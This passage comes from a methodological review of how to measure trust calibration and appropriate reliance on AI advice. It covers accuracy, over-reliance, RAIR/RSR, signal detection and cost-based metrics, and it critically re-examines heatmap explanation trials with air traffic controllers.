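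The approach-withdrawal index is based on a theory that the left frontal part of the brain is more active when people are drawn towards something, and the right when they want to avoid it. Alpha waves are usually weaker where the brain is more active. If alpha is 9 units on the right and 7 on the left, the index is +2, which indicates approach. Researchers have also used the index to study responses to anti-smoking advertisements and poetry. In an air traffic trial, a positive value could mean that the controller likes the look of the heatmap, so it does not show that the controller believes the advice is right.

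EEG can follow changes from second to second without asking the controller anything, which makes it a useful supplement to ratings. But Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue, stress and electrical noise can affect it. They also did not record speed, accuracy or error rates, so they could not tell whether a change in workload led to better decisions. Neither index has a value that corresponds to an aid being right 70% of the time, so EEG alone cannot show that trust is too high.

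### Turning ratings into a measure of calibration

A rating can measure calibration if the researcher changes the aid's reliability and asks for the rating at each level. Suppose that a controller works through four blocks of 20 advisories with each display. After each block, the controller estimates how many of the next 100 advisories would be right under the same conditions. The answers might be:

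| Advisories right in the block | Estimate without heatmap | Estimate with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% | 88% |
| 70% | 68% | 86% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% |
| **Average: 75%** | **72%** | **87%** |

The *level* of trust is the average estimate minus the average reliability. It is −3 points without the heatmap (slight distrust) and +12 points with it (overtrust). The *slope* is the change in the estimate for each point of change in reliability. Without the heatmap, the estimate falls by 24 points while reliability falls by 30, so the slope is 0.8. With the heatmap, the estimate falls by only 6 points, so the slope is 0.2. When the answers do not lie on a straight line, the researcher can fit one, T = a + bR, where T is the estimate, R is the reliability and b is the slope.

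This heatmap raised average trust by 15 points but made calibration much worse, and in the least reliable block the controller overestimated the aid by 24 points. A trial that reported only average trust would miss the worse calibration. The slope isn't enough by itself either, because someone who always estimated 20 points too low would have a perfect slope of 1 and still distrust the aid.

A score from the 12-item scale can't be compared directly with the aid's reliability, because a score of 5.4 out of 7 doesn't mean that the operator expects 77% of the advice to be right. The researcher can still see whether the score falls when the aid gets worse, and whether it falls less with a heatmap.

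Several details of the design affect the result:

- *Number of errors.* The researcher should fix how many advisories are right in each block. If chance decided, an aid with 70% reliability could easily get 12 or 16 right out of 20, and the controller would be judging a different aid from the one in the analysis.
- *Order.* People may take time to notice a change. If reliability only ever falls, slow learners will seem to overtrust the aid, and if it only rises, they will seem to distrust it. Different controllers should therefore get the blocks in different orders.
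- *Feedback.* Controllers who reject a turn never see what it would have done. The researcher can replay the outcome, but should do so equally for both displays.
- *Averaging.* If one controller estimates 90% and another 50%, their average matches an aid that is right 70% of the time, although neither is calibrated. The researcher should calculate level and slope for each person first.

Such comparisons are rare. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and found that none included a formal calibration analysis.

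### How well ratings predict behaviour

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether trust ratings predict decisions. In each of two versions, 30 people answered science questions, and in a third, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with the person's behaviour on the next problem, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

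People with higher trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Across the three versions, trust correlated at 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance, the share of wrong AI answers people switched to. Trust correlated at −0.90 to −0.74 with under-reliance, the share of right AI answers they refused. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. If the same pattern holds for controllers, a heatmap that only raises trust would lead them to accept more advice, both good and bad.

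Srinivasan and Thomason calculated these correlations by grouping the cases by trust rating, finding a rate for each group, and correlating the ratings with those rates, giving larger groups more weight. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so the correlations do not describe how well a rating predicts one decision. Suppose people accept 20 of 100 wrong answers at a trust rating of 2, 30 of 100 at a rating of 5, and 40 of 100 at a rating of 8. The three rates lie on a straight line, so the correlation across groups is 1, but across the 300 individual decisions it is only 0.18.

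The groups also mix differences between people with changes within each person. If some participants were both more trusting and more easily persuaded throughout, raising one person's trust might change their behaviour less than the correlations suggest. Trust levels were not randomly assigned, so the results cannot show that trust caused the switching.

Researchers still need to ask people to rate their trust, because the aid's record does not predict those ratings accurately. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from past results, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust that new participants reported.

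Ratings also cannot replace a record of what people accept and reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In one experiment that Fike and colleagues reviewed, people who saw an AI make mistakes lowered their trust ratings more than they reduced their reliance on its advice. A fall in ratings after an error may therefore exaggerate how much more carefully operators will treat the next advisory.

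## Measuring appropriate reliance from accepted and rejected advice

At least half a dozen formulas measure how well operators used advice, based on which advisories were right and which ones the operators accepted. The score from the most common formula can improve even when operators accept more wrong advice.

In a hypothetical trial, operators receive 200 advisories without a heatmap and 200 comparable advisories with one. In each set, 180 are right and 20 are wrong.

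| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 144 | 162 |
| Right advice rejected | 36 | 18 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 13 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 7 |

These counts are enough to calculate four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | accepted ÷ all advice | 76% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy (appropriate decisions) | (right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all advice | 78% | 84.5% |
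| Over-reliance | wrong accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 40% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | right rejected ÷ all right advice | 20% | 10% |

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. If operators can only accept or reject the advice, it is the same as the acceptance rate. Unlike accuracy, under-reliance and over-reliance, it does not depend on whether the advice was correct. Accuracy and under-reliance both improve with the heatmap, but over-reliance gets much worse.

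### Why accuracy hides the extra errors

Accuracy weights every decision equally, and this aid produces nine right advisories for every wrong one. The 18 extra right advisories that operators accept with the heatmap therefore outweigh the 5 extra wrong ones. An operator who accepted all 200 advisories without looking would score 90%, higher than either result in the table, but would also accept all 20 wrong ones.

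It helps to compare accuracy with what operators would achieve by accepting advice at random. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the formula. If A is the share of advice that people accept and p is the share that is right, then

$$\text{Expected accuracy} = A\,p + (1-A)(1-p)$$

If operators had accepted the same share of advice at random, their accuracy would have been 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 70.8% without the heatmap and 80% with it. Their actual accuracy was 7.2 points above this chance level without the heatmap but only 4.5 points above it with the heatmap. They scored higher with the heatmap because they accepted more advice from an aid that is usually right.

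Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a measure of the quality of reliance, Q, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. At an acceptance rate of 76%, accuracy can lie anywhere between 66% and 86%, so an accuracy of 78% gives Q = 0.60. At 87.5%, the range is 77.5% to 97.5%, and an accuracy of 84.5% gives Q = 0.35. For acceptance rates between 10% and 90% with this aid, Q equals the share of wrong advice that operators reject. Q also falls when operators simply accept more advice. Random acceptance would give 0.24 at the lower rate and 0.125 at the higher one, so a drop in Q does not prove that judgement has got worse.

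*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on used-car prices. The 240 participants decided whether a seller's price was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, both below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. The second group accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Differences between the study's four groups were statistically clear for right advice but not for wrong advice, which was only a quarter of the total.

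### What the operator's first answer adds

Accepting an advisory may mean that the advice changed the operator's mind, or that the operator had already chosen the same turn. To separate these cases, the researcher asks for the operator's own answer before showing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this procedure:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

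$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

RAIR (relative AI reliance) and RSR (relative self-reliance) both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Both exclude cases in which the operator's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

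To calculate them for the 200 advisories, treat each case for now as a yes-or-no question, so that two wrong answers are always the same answer. The first answers might have been:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Followed the advice, without heatmap | Followed the advice, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 14 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 8 |
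| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 | 5 |

RAIR rises from 28% (14/50) to 64% (32/50), while RSR falls from 80% (12/15) to 47% (7/15). The *switch fraction*, the share of all 65 disagreements in which the operator switched to the advice, rises from 26% to 62%.

The first answers also show which accepted errors the advice caused. In 5 cases with the heatmap and 5 without it, the operator would have made the same mistake alone. Operators abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 3 cases without the heatmap and 8 with it, so the advice caused all of the additional errors.

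Reporting only RAIR or only RSR can mislead, because a change that improves one often worsens the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only the features behind the advice, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

A high RSR can also come from stubbornness. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. For one group, the software highlighted the words that most influenced the advice, much as an attribution map colours parts of an image. In the group without highlighting, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR was only 29.6%, which means people switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time and to right advice about 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign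 that people could recognise wrong advice, but because the two switching rates were so close, people were mostly reluctant to switch at all.

With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant difference, and RSR fell slightly to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. This is mildly encouraging, since people became more willing to accept correct advice without clearly accepting more errors. Average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change.

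Asking for a first answer before showing the advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision before the advice arrives. A controller who has to state a plan for every conflict may also think harder about the traffic than usual. One compromise is to ask for a first answer on a random selection of advisories and check whether acceptance differs between those and the rest.

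### Which measures researchers use

The review by Raees and Papangelis shows how varied the practice is. Of its 22 experiments, 20 collected a first answer in at least part of the study. The experiments reported these measures:

| Measure | Experiments using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
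| Accuracy in cases of initial disagreement | 5 |

In the 200-advisory example, accuracy in cases of initial disagreement rises from 40% to 60%, so this measure, like overall accuracy, does not show the extra errors. More experiments measured over-reliance than under-reliance, but without measuring both, it would be hard to judge a heatmap that reduced one by increasing the other.

The name of a measure is not enough to compare two experiments, because researchers divide by different totals. Three versions of over-reliance give very different percentages for the same operators:

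| Version | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong advice | 8/20 = 40% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Share of wrong advice that contradicted the first answer | 3/15 = 20% | 8/15 = 53% |
| Share of all disagreements | 3/65 = 5% | 8/65 = 12% |

Srinivasan and Thomason use the second version, and the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives the third. The third is the hardest to interpret because it depends on how often the aid is right. If the aid made fewer errors, the percentage would fall even if operators were just as easily misled.

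That appendix also misprints two formulas. The fraction for RSR has the same numerator and denominator, and the fraction for a measure called weight of advice is upside down. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formula for RSR, along with those for the agreement and switch fractions.

### Sensitivity and bias

When operators accept more wrong advice, they may have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, or more willing to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory can separate these two explanations using only H, the acceptance rate for right advice, and F, the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

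The theory assumes that each advisory gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right advisories make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The operator accepts any advisory whose impression is above some threshold. Two numbers then describe the operator:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

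The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(80%) = 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means the operator leans towards accepting advice.

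For the 200 advisories:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| H | 80%, z = 0.84 | 90%, z = 1.28 |
| F | 40%, z = −0.25 | 65%, z = 0.39 |
| **d′** | **1.09** | **0.90** |
| **c** | **−0.29** | **−0.83** |

The threshold changed more than sensitivity did. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.09 while operators accepted 90% of the right advice, they would have accepted about 11.5 wrong advisories. Greater willingness to accept advice therefore accounts for roughly 3.5 of the 5 extra errors, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest. With only 20 wrong advisories in each set, a drop of 0.2 in d′ could easily be due to chance.

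Among the 65 disagreements alone, d′ is about 0.26 without the heatmap and 0.27 with it, so operators judged advice that contradicted them about equally well in both conditions, but switched to it more often with the heatmap. Overall sensitivity fell because their first answers, which had helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice, now had less influence on the final decision. Researchers who report d′ should therefore say whether it covers all the advice or only the disagreements.

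Applying the same formulas to Mishra and colleagues' averages gives a d′ of about 0.31 for people who saw only the overall verdict and 0.38 for those who saw the detailed display. The corresponding values of c are −0.31 and −0.56, so the detailed display mainly made people more willing to accept advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a related effect, in which overall accuracy was similar across designs but people who received recommendations, including experts, needed less evidence before they decided.

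Accepting advice more readily can be appropriate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time. These rates imply a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of +0.63. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and followed the AI too little.

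If operators accept all or none of the advice in one category, z becomes infinite. To avoid this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of advisories. An operator who accepted none of 20 wrong advisories would then have F = 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The researcher should apply the correction to every condition. In the example it changes d′ only slightly, to 1.08 and 0.90. That paper also counts correcting an error, rather than accepting good advice, as a hit. This does not affect d′, but it reverses the sign of c, so readers need to check which convention a study uses.

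### Putting a cost on each error

Neither accuracy nor d′ takes account of the fact that accepting a dangerous turn is worse than rejecting a good one. If accepting a wrong advisory costs k times as much as rejecting a right one, the total cost is

$$\text{Cost} = \text{right advice rejected} + k \times \text{wrong advice accepted}$$

With the heatmap, the weighted error score falls from 44 to 31 at k = 1 but rises from 116 to 148 at k = 10. The two displays have equal scores at k = 18/5 = 3.6, so the display without the heatmap is better for anyone who considers an accepted error more than 3.6 times as bad as a rejected good solution.

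The cost ratio also determines how willing operators should be to accept. They should accept an advisory only if the probability that it is right exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 91% for k = 10. In signal detection terms, the best threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{k(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

For an aid that is right 90% of the time and operators with a d′ of 1.09, this gives a c of −2.0 when k = 1 and +0.1 when k = 10. The operators without a heatmap had a c of −0.29, which was too strict for k = 1 and too lenient for k = 10. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, so the sign of c alone does not show whether people rely too much.

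Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, combine costs with first answers. They compare operators with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the first answer and the advice. With one point for each right decision, the comparison has four steps:

1. *Find the baseline.* This is the better of two fixed policies. Always following the advice scores 180 and always keeping the first answer scores 145, so the baseline is 180.
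2. *Find the benchmark.* This is the best score the ideal decision-maker could expect from the available information. If that information always revealed which answer was right, the score would be 195, since the first answer and the advice are both wrong in 5 cases.
3. *Find the best score at the operators' own switching rate.* Operators without the heatmap switched 17 times. Had they chosen the best 17 cases, they would have scored 162. With the heatmap they switched 40 times and could have scored 185.
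4. *Compare these with the real scores*, which were 156 and 169.

The gap between steps 2 and 3 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The gap between steps 3 and 4 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 195 − 162 = 33 | 195 − 185 = 10 |
| Discrimination loss | 162 − 156 = 6 | 185 − 169 = 16 |

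Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 15 points, to compare different tasks. In this example, most of the loss without the heatmap comes from switching too rarely, while most of the loss with it comes from switching in the wrong cases. Operators were no worse at judging when to switch with the heatmap, since random switching at the same rates would have scored about 154 and 167, and they beat it by roughly 2 points both times. The benchmark of 195 is an upper bound because no real display would always show who was right.

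Guo and colleagues used this method to re-analyse a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan that included a heatmap over the text. Reliance loss was similar whether people saw the heatmap or a statement of the AI's accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten nearly every group, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people could improve on the AI's decisions. A trial with controllers has the same weakness if the aid is wrong only when the controllers would be wrong too.

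This framework is useful for an aviation trial mainly because researchers can choose how to score decisions. Instead of awarding one point per right decision, they can set a penalty for delay and a much larger one for lost separation without changing the four steps.

### When several solutions are safe

All the formulas so far count rejecting a correct advisory as a mistake. In air traffic control it often is not, because a controller who rejects a safe turn may choose an equally safe climb. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed these measures mostly on tasks with one fixed answer, where people could only accept or reject the advice.

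Counting safe outcomes can reverse the result of the example. Assume that every accepted wrong advisory leads to a loss of separation, and that when operators reject advice, their own solution is safe in a share q of cases. Operators without the heatmap rejected 48 advisories and those with it rejected 25, so the numbers of safe outcomes are

$$144 + 48q \quad \text{without the heatmap} \qquad\qquad 162 + 25q \quad \text{with it}$$

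The number of safe outcomes is the same with and without the heatmap when q is about 78%. If operators' own solutions are always safe, there are 192 safe outcomes without the heatmap and 187 with it, so the heatmap condition has 5 fewer safe outcomes despite having 13 more accurate decisions. Professional controllers' own solutions are likely to be safe well over 78% of the time, so when they reject good advice they probably lose mainly time and effort.

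To score safety, researchers can count an instruction as correct if it would keep the aircraft separated from all others for the next ten minutes without further action. A simulator can apply this rule to the advisory, the controller's first plan and the final instruction. Researchers can score delay, extra distance and fuel separately, so that a safe but inefficient solution does not count as a safety error.

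This rule makes RAIR hard to use with experts. RAIR covers only cases in which the first plan was wrong, and experienced controllers may produce very few of those. RSR is more practical, since the researcher can have the aid give wrong advice in situations that controllers usually solve.

### Scoring an adjusted heading

A controller may also use part of the advice, for example by turning an aircraft 12 degrees when the aid recommended 15. Recording this as a rejection would understate the aid's influence, while calling it an acceptance would ignore the controller's correction. Scoring influence and safety separately is better.

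For influence, the researcher can use the weight of advice, which Raees and Papangelis found in only one of their 22 experiments. With the fraction the right way up, it is

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

If the controller first planned a turn of 5 degrees right, the aid advised 15 and the controller chose 12, the weight is 7/10 = 0.7, meaning the controller moved 70% of the way to the advice. The weight is undefined if the first plan and the advice are the same, and erratic if they are only a degree or two apart. It also doesn't show the direction of the change, so the researcher should check that the controller moved towards the advice. Changing the aircraft's altitude or moving the other aircraft is a different kind of solution and belongs in its own category.

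For safety, the researcher runs the final instruction through the simulator and compares it with the advice. Suppose that two aircraft are at the same level, the minimum is 5 nautical miles, and the advised turn of 15 degrees would leave only 4.2. A correction score can show how much of the shortfall the controller removed:

$$\text{Correction} = \frac{\text{final distance} - \text{advised distance}}{5 - \text{advised distance}}$$

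The researcher sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

| Controller's response | Closest distance | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 15 degrees right | 4.2 miles | 0 | Error accepted |
| Changes it to 17 degrees | 4.6 miles | 0.5 | Error partly corrected, still unsafe |
| Changes it to 22 degrees | 5.7 miles | 1 | Error corrected |
| Turns the aircraft left instead | 6.5 miles | 1 | Advice replaced by a safe solution |

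The controller who chose 17 degrees noticed that something was wrong but stayed too close to the advice. In a yes-or-no measure such as d′, this still counts as accepting wrong advice, because the aircraft lose separation. The correction score is a useful additional result because a heatmap might lead controllers to make larger corrections without changing how often they correct fully.

When the advice is right, any adjustment that keeps the aircraft safely apart should receive the full score for appropriate reliance. A controller who turns an aircraft 20 degrees instead of 15 to gain a wider margin has not under-relied on the aid. An adjustment that turns a safe solution into an unsafe one is a serious error, and the researcher should report it separately from ordinary rejections.

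### Weighting errors by lost separation

Accepted errors also differ in severity. A pair of aircraft that pass 4.8 miles apart at the same level have lost separation, and so have a pair that pass half a mile apart. A simple severity score uses the horizontal distance h in nautical miles and the vertical distance v in feet:

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \max\left(\frac{h}{5}, \frac{v}{1000}\right)\right)$$

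The inner maximum reflects the rule that aircraft need only one of the two minima. The researcher calculates s throughout the encounter and keeps the highest value:

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 300 feet | 0.2 |
| 1 mile | 300 feet | 0.7 |
| 1 mile | 1,100 feet | 0 |

Where local rules set different minima, those figures replace 5 and 1,000. The score doesn't account for how fast the aircraft are closing or how much time remains to correct the problem, so a safety specialist should review the worst cases individually.

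Weighting errors by severity can change how two displays compare. For example, the 8 errors accepted without the heatmap might consist of 6 with a severity of 0.1 and 2 with a severity of 0.5, for a total of 1.6. The 13 accepted with the heatmap might consist of 12 with a severity of 0.1 and 1 with a severity of 0.5, for a total of 1.7. The heatmap display is then only slightly worse, despite five more accepted errors. If the researcher squares the severities first to give serious errors extra weight, the heatmap display is better, with a total of 0.37 compared with 0.56 without the heatmap.

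The choice of weights can decide the result, so the researcher should agree on them with controllers and safety staff before seeing any data. The researcher should also report the unweighted number of accepted errors beside the weighted total, so that readers who prefer other weights can judge how much the weighting changes the result.

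## What trials of heatmaps with air traffic controllers found

The most direct evidence on heatmaps in air traffic control comes from one experiment, which the ARTIMATION project ran in Toulouse with 21 controllers and student controllers. Three papers report the results. None shows that the heatmap raised trust, and two give conflicting accounts of whether participants wanted to use it. Other trials have tested different kinds of explanation, and one found signs of overtrust.

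### How the software made the heatmap

The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good solution by repeatedly changing and recombining earlier attempts. Each attempt, called a candidate, is a complete set of flight paths for the aircraft involved, with some paths altered and others left alone. As Hurter and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works in a loop:

1. Score every candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give.
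2. Keep mostly the best candidates, plus some others so that the search stays broad.
3. Make new candidates by altering paths or by combining parts of existing candidates, then return to step 1.

The plain display, which the researchers call a "black box", showed only the best candidate solution. It drew the new paths, numbered the instructions in order and gave the closest distance between the aircraft. The display is less opaque than its name suggests, because a controller can see directly from the closest distance how much margin the solution leaves.

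For the heatmap, the software also used other candidates that the algorithm had explored. It coloured paths green if they kept the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and red if they did not. To turn separate lines into areas, it blurred each path and added the results together. In simplified form, the green density at a point x is

$$D(x) = \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{d_i(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

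where d_i(x) is the distance from x to the i-th safe path and σ sets the amount of blur. If σ were 2 miles, a path through the point would add 1, a path 2 miles away would add 0.61 and a path 4 miles away would add 0.14, for a total of about 1.7. The red density works the same way.

This map comes from the algorithm's own search, so it avoids the main problem with attribution maps, which is that they may not reflect the model at all. Controllers could still misread it, because its density depends on how often the algorithm explored an area, and a blank area may be safe but unexplored. Some red paths are also legal, since the map turns red when separation falls below 7 miles and the usual minimum is 5.

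A path's safety also depends on what the other aircraft does. Suppose two aircraft will conflict if both fly straight, but not if either turns left. The straight path is green for each aircraft because each can fly it safely if the other turns. A controller who chose both straight paths would cause the conflict. Green and red overlap as a warning where a path is safe only if the other aircraft moves far enough, but the map does not show which pairs of paths are safe together.

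The third display, the storyboard, showed the solution as a series of pictures. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do after a delay.

### The experiment in Toulouse

The participants were 11 experts and 10 students at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. (The abstract of the 2024 paper reverses the group sizes.) Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. They had an average of 15 years of operational experience. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

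The researchers built ten scenarios from a 2016 traffic recording, set them in a fictitious sector and added conflicts. Some were easy and others hard, a classification they checked with three controllers. Each scenario had four steps:

1. The participant watched a 45-second video of the traffic.
2. The advice appeared in one of the three displays for up to 60 seconds. Participants could move on after 30.
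3. The participant drew the solution they wanted to use.
4. The participant said whether they agreed with the advice and rated how well they understood it.

Participants saw three scenarios with each display, and the first scenario was a warm-up. The researchers varied the order of displays and scenarios so that practice and fatigue would not favour one display. After using each display, participants rated it on a questionnaire with a five-point scale. The only item about trust was "I felt confident when using the tool".

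The experiment gave the heatmap a better chance than it would have in operations, because the controllers had at least 30 seconds and no other traffic to manage. One expert told the researchers that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool".

### The 2022 and 2024 papers

The first results came from Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, who reported the ratings of nine experts. Some of the averages were:

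| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Plain | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the new decision support interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

The experts gave the heatmap the highest confidence rating but liked the plain display much more. The 2022 paper's conclusion that more explanation increases trust is too strong. The heatmap's average confidence rating was a third of a point higher than the plain display's, and this gap would disappear if three of the nine experts had each rated the heatmap one point lower. The paper reports no statistical test of the gap.

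The heatmap also did not improve the experts' understanding of why the algorithm chose its solution, although that was its purpose. They rated this understanding at 4.33 in easy scenarios and 3.44 in hard ones, whether they used the heatmap or the plain display.

The paper gives two descriptions of its participants that cannot refer to the same group. The methods section describes 16 people aged 21 to 29, while the results section describes nine experts with more than 10 years of experience.

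In 2024, Hurter and colleagues reported tests on all 21 participants and found no significant difference in trust between the displays. Students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = 0.009), whichever display they used. On acceptability, which combined the last two statements in the table, the plain display scored higher than the heatmap (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). The preference for the plain display over the heatmap was significant among experts (p = 0.021) but not among students.

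The 2024 paper also includes a table of average ratings without identifying the raters. They are almost certainly the nine experts from 2022. The table repeats every average printed in the text of the 2022 paper except the heatmap's score for future use, which is 2.33 in 2022 and 2.23 in 2024. The plain display's trust score of 2.89 also fits nine raters. The average of nine whole-number ratings must be a multiple of one-ninth, and 2.89 is 26/9, but no set of 21, 11 or 10 such ratings has an average that rounds to 2.89. Nine ratings cannot average 2.23 either, so that figure is probably a misprint of 2.33.

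The paper gives no average trust rating for all 21 participants, although a reader could easily take the table as evidence that the full group trusted the heatmap slightly more. The test on the full group is also weak evidence that participants trusted the displays equally. If the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, a trial with 21 people would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true average difference of a third of a point. The 2024 paper's conclusion nevertheless lists improved trust among the project's outcomes.

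In the interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. The 2022 paper reports that eight of nine did. If those nine were among the 11, the researchers must have counted at least one person differently. That person may have been the expert who, according to the 2024 paper, also liked the idea of the heatmap. Experts complained that the coloured areas cluttered the radar screen and made it hard to tell aircraft apart. They also objected to red, which controllers associate with a need for immediate action.

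The 2024 paper reports that students generally favoured the heatmap, but by its own count, six preferred the plain display, three the heatmap and one the storyboard. Those who liked the heatmap found it visually appealing and valued the freedom to work out their own solution. Participants also said that the green areas left room to consider things the algorithm might ignore, such as turbulence.

### The journal article's opposite result

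The journal article by Cartocci and colleagues, accepted in November 2025, compares only the heatmap and the plain display. It reports that participants were significantly more willing to use the tool with the heatmap (F(1,19) = 4.453, p = 0.048). The willingness score combines the same two statements that the 2024 paper used to measure acceptability, but the 2024 result favoured the plain display.

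Both papers appear to describe the same people. The number of experts and students, their ages, the number of women in each group and the experts' jobs all match. The descriptions of the procedure differ:

| | 2024 paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Plain, heatmap, storyboard | Plain, heatmap |
| Scenarios per display | 1 warm-up, 2 analysed | 1 warm-up, 1 analysed |
| Maximum session length | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
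| Acceptability or willingness to use | Plain display higher, p = 0.033 | Heatmap higher, p = 0.048 |
| Trust rating | No significant difference between displays | No result reported |

Analysing fewer scenarios should not reverse the result, because participants rated their willingness once per display rather than once per scenario. Leaving out the storyboard would not change the ratings of the other two displays either.

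The article's F and p values agree with the sums of squares in its tables, but an F value shows only the size of a difference, not its direction. The article plots the average ratings without printing them. The printed sums of squares, 0.240 for the display and 0.035 for the interaction between display and expertise, do allow a partial check. Let m be the average of the two groups' gaps between displays, and Δ the difference between those gaps. With 11 experts and 10 students,

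$$0.240 = \frac{2 \times 11 \times 10}{21}\,m^2 \qquad\qquad 0.035 = \frac{11 \times 10}{2 \times 21}\,\Delta^2$$

This gives m = 0.15 and Δ = 0.12, so the gap was about 0.21 in one group and about 0.09 in the other. Both gaps have the same sign, meaning experts and students favoured the same display on average.

In the 2022 ratings, the nine experts gave the plain display an average of 3.5 over the two statements and the heatmap 2.5, a total of 9 points in favour of the plain display. If these nine were among the 11 experts, the other two could have contributed at most 8 points in the heatmap's favour, because the largest possible gap for one person is 4 points. The 11 experts as a group must then have favoured the plain display. According to the sums of squares, the students must in that case have favoured it too, so the significant difference would be in the opposite direction to the one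 the article reports.

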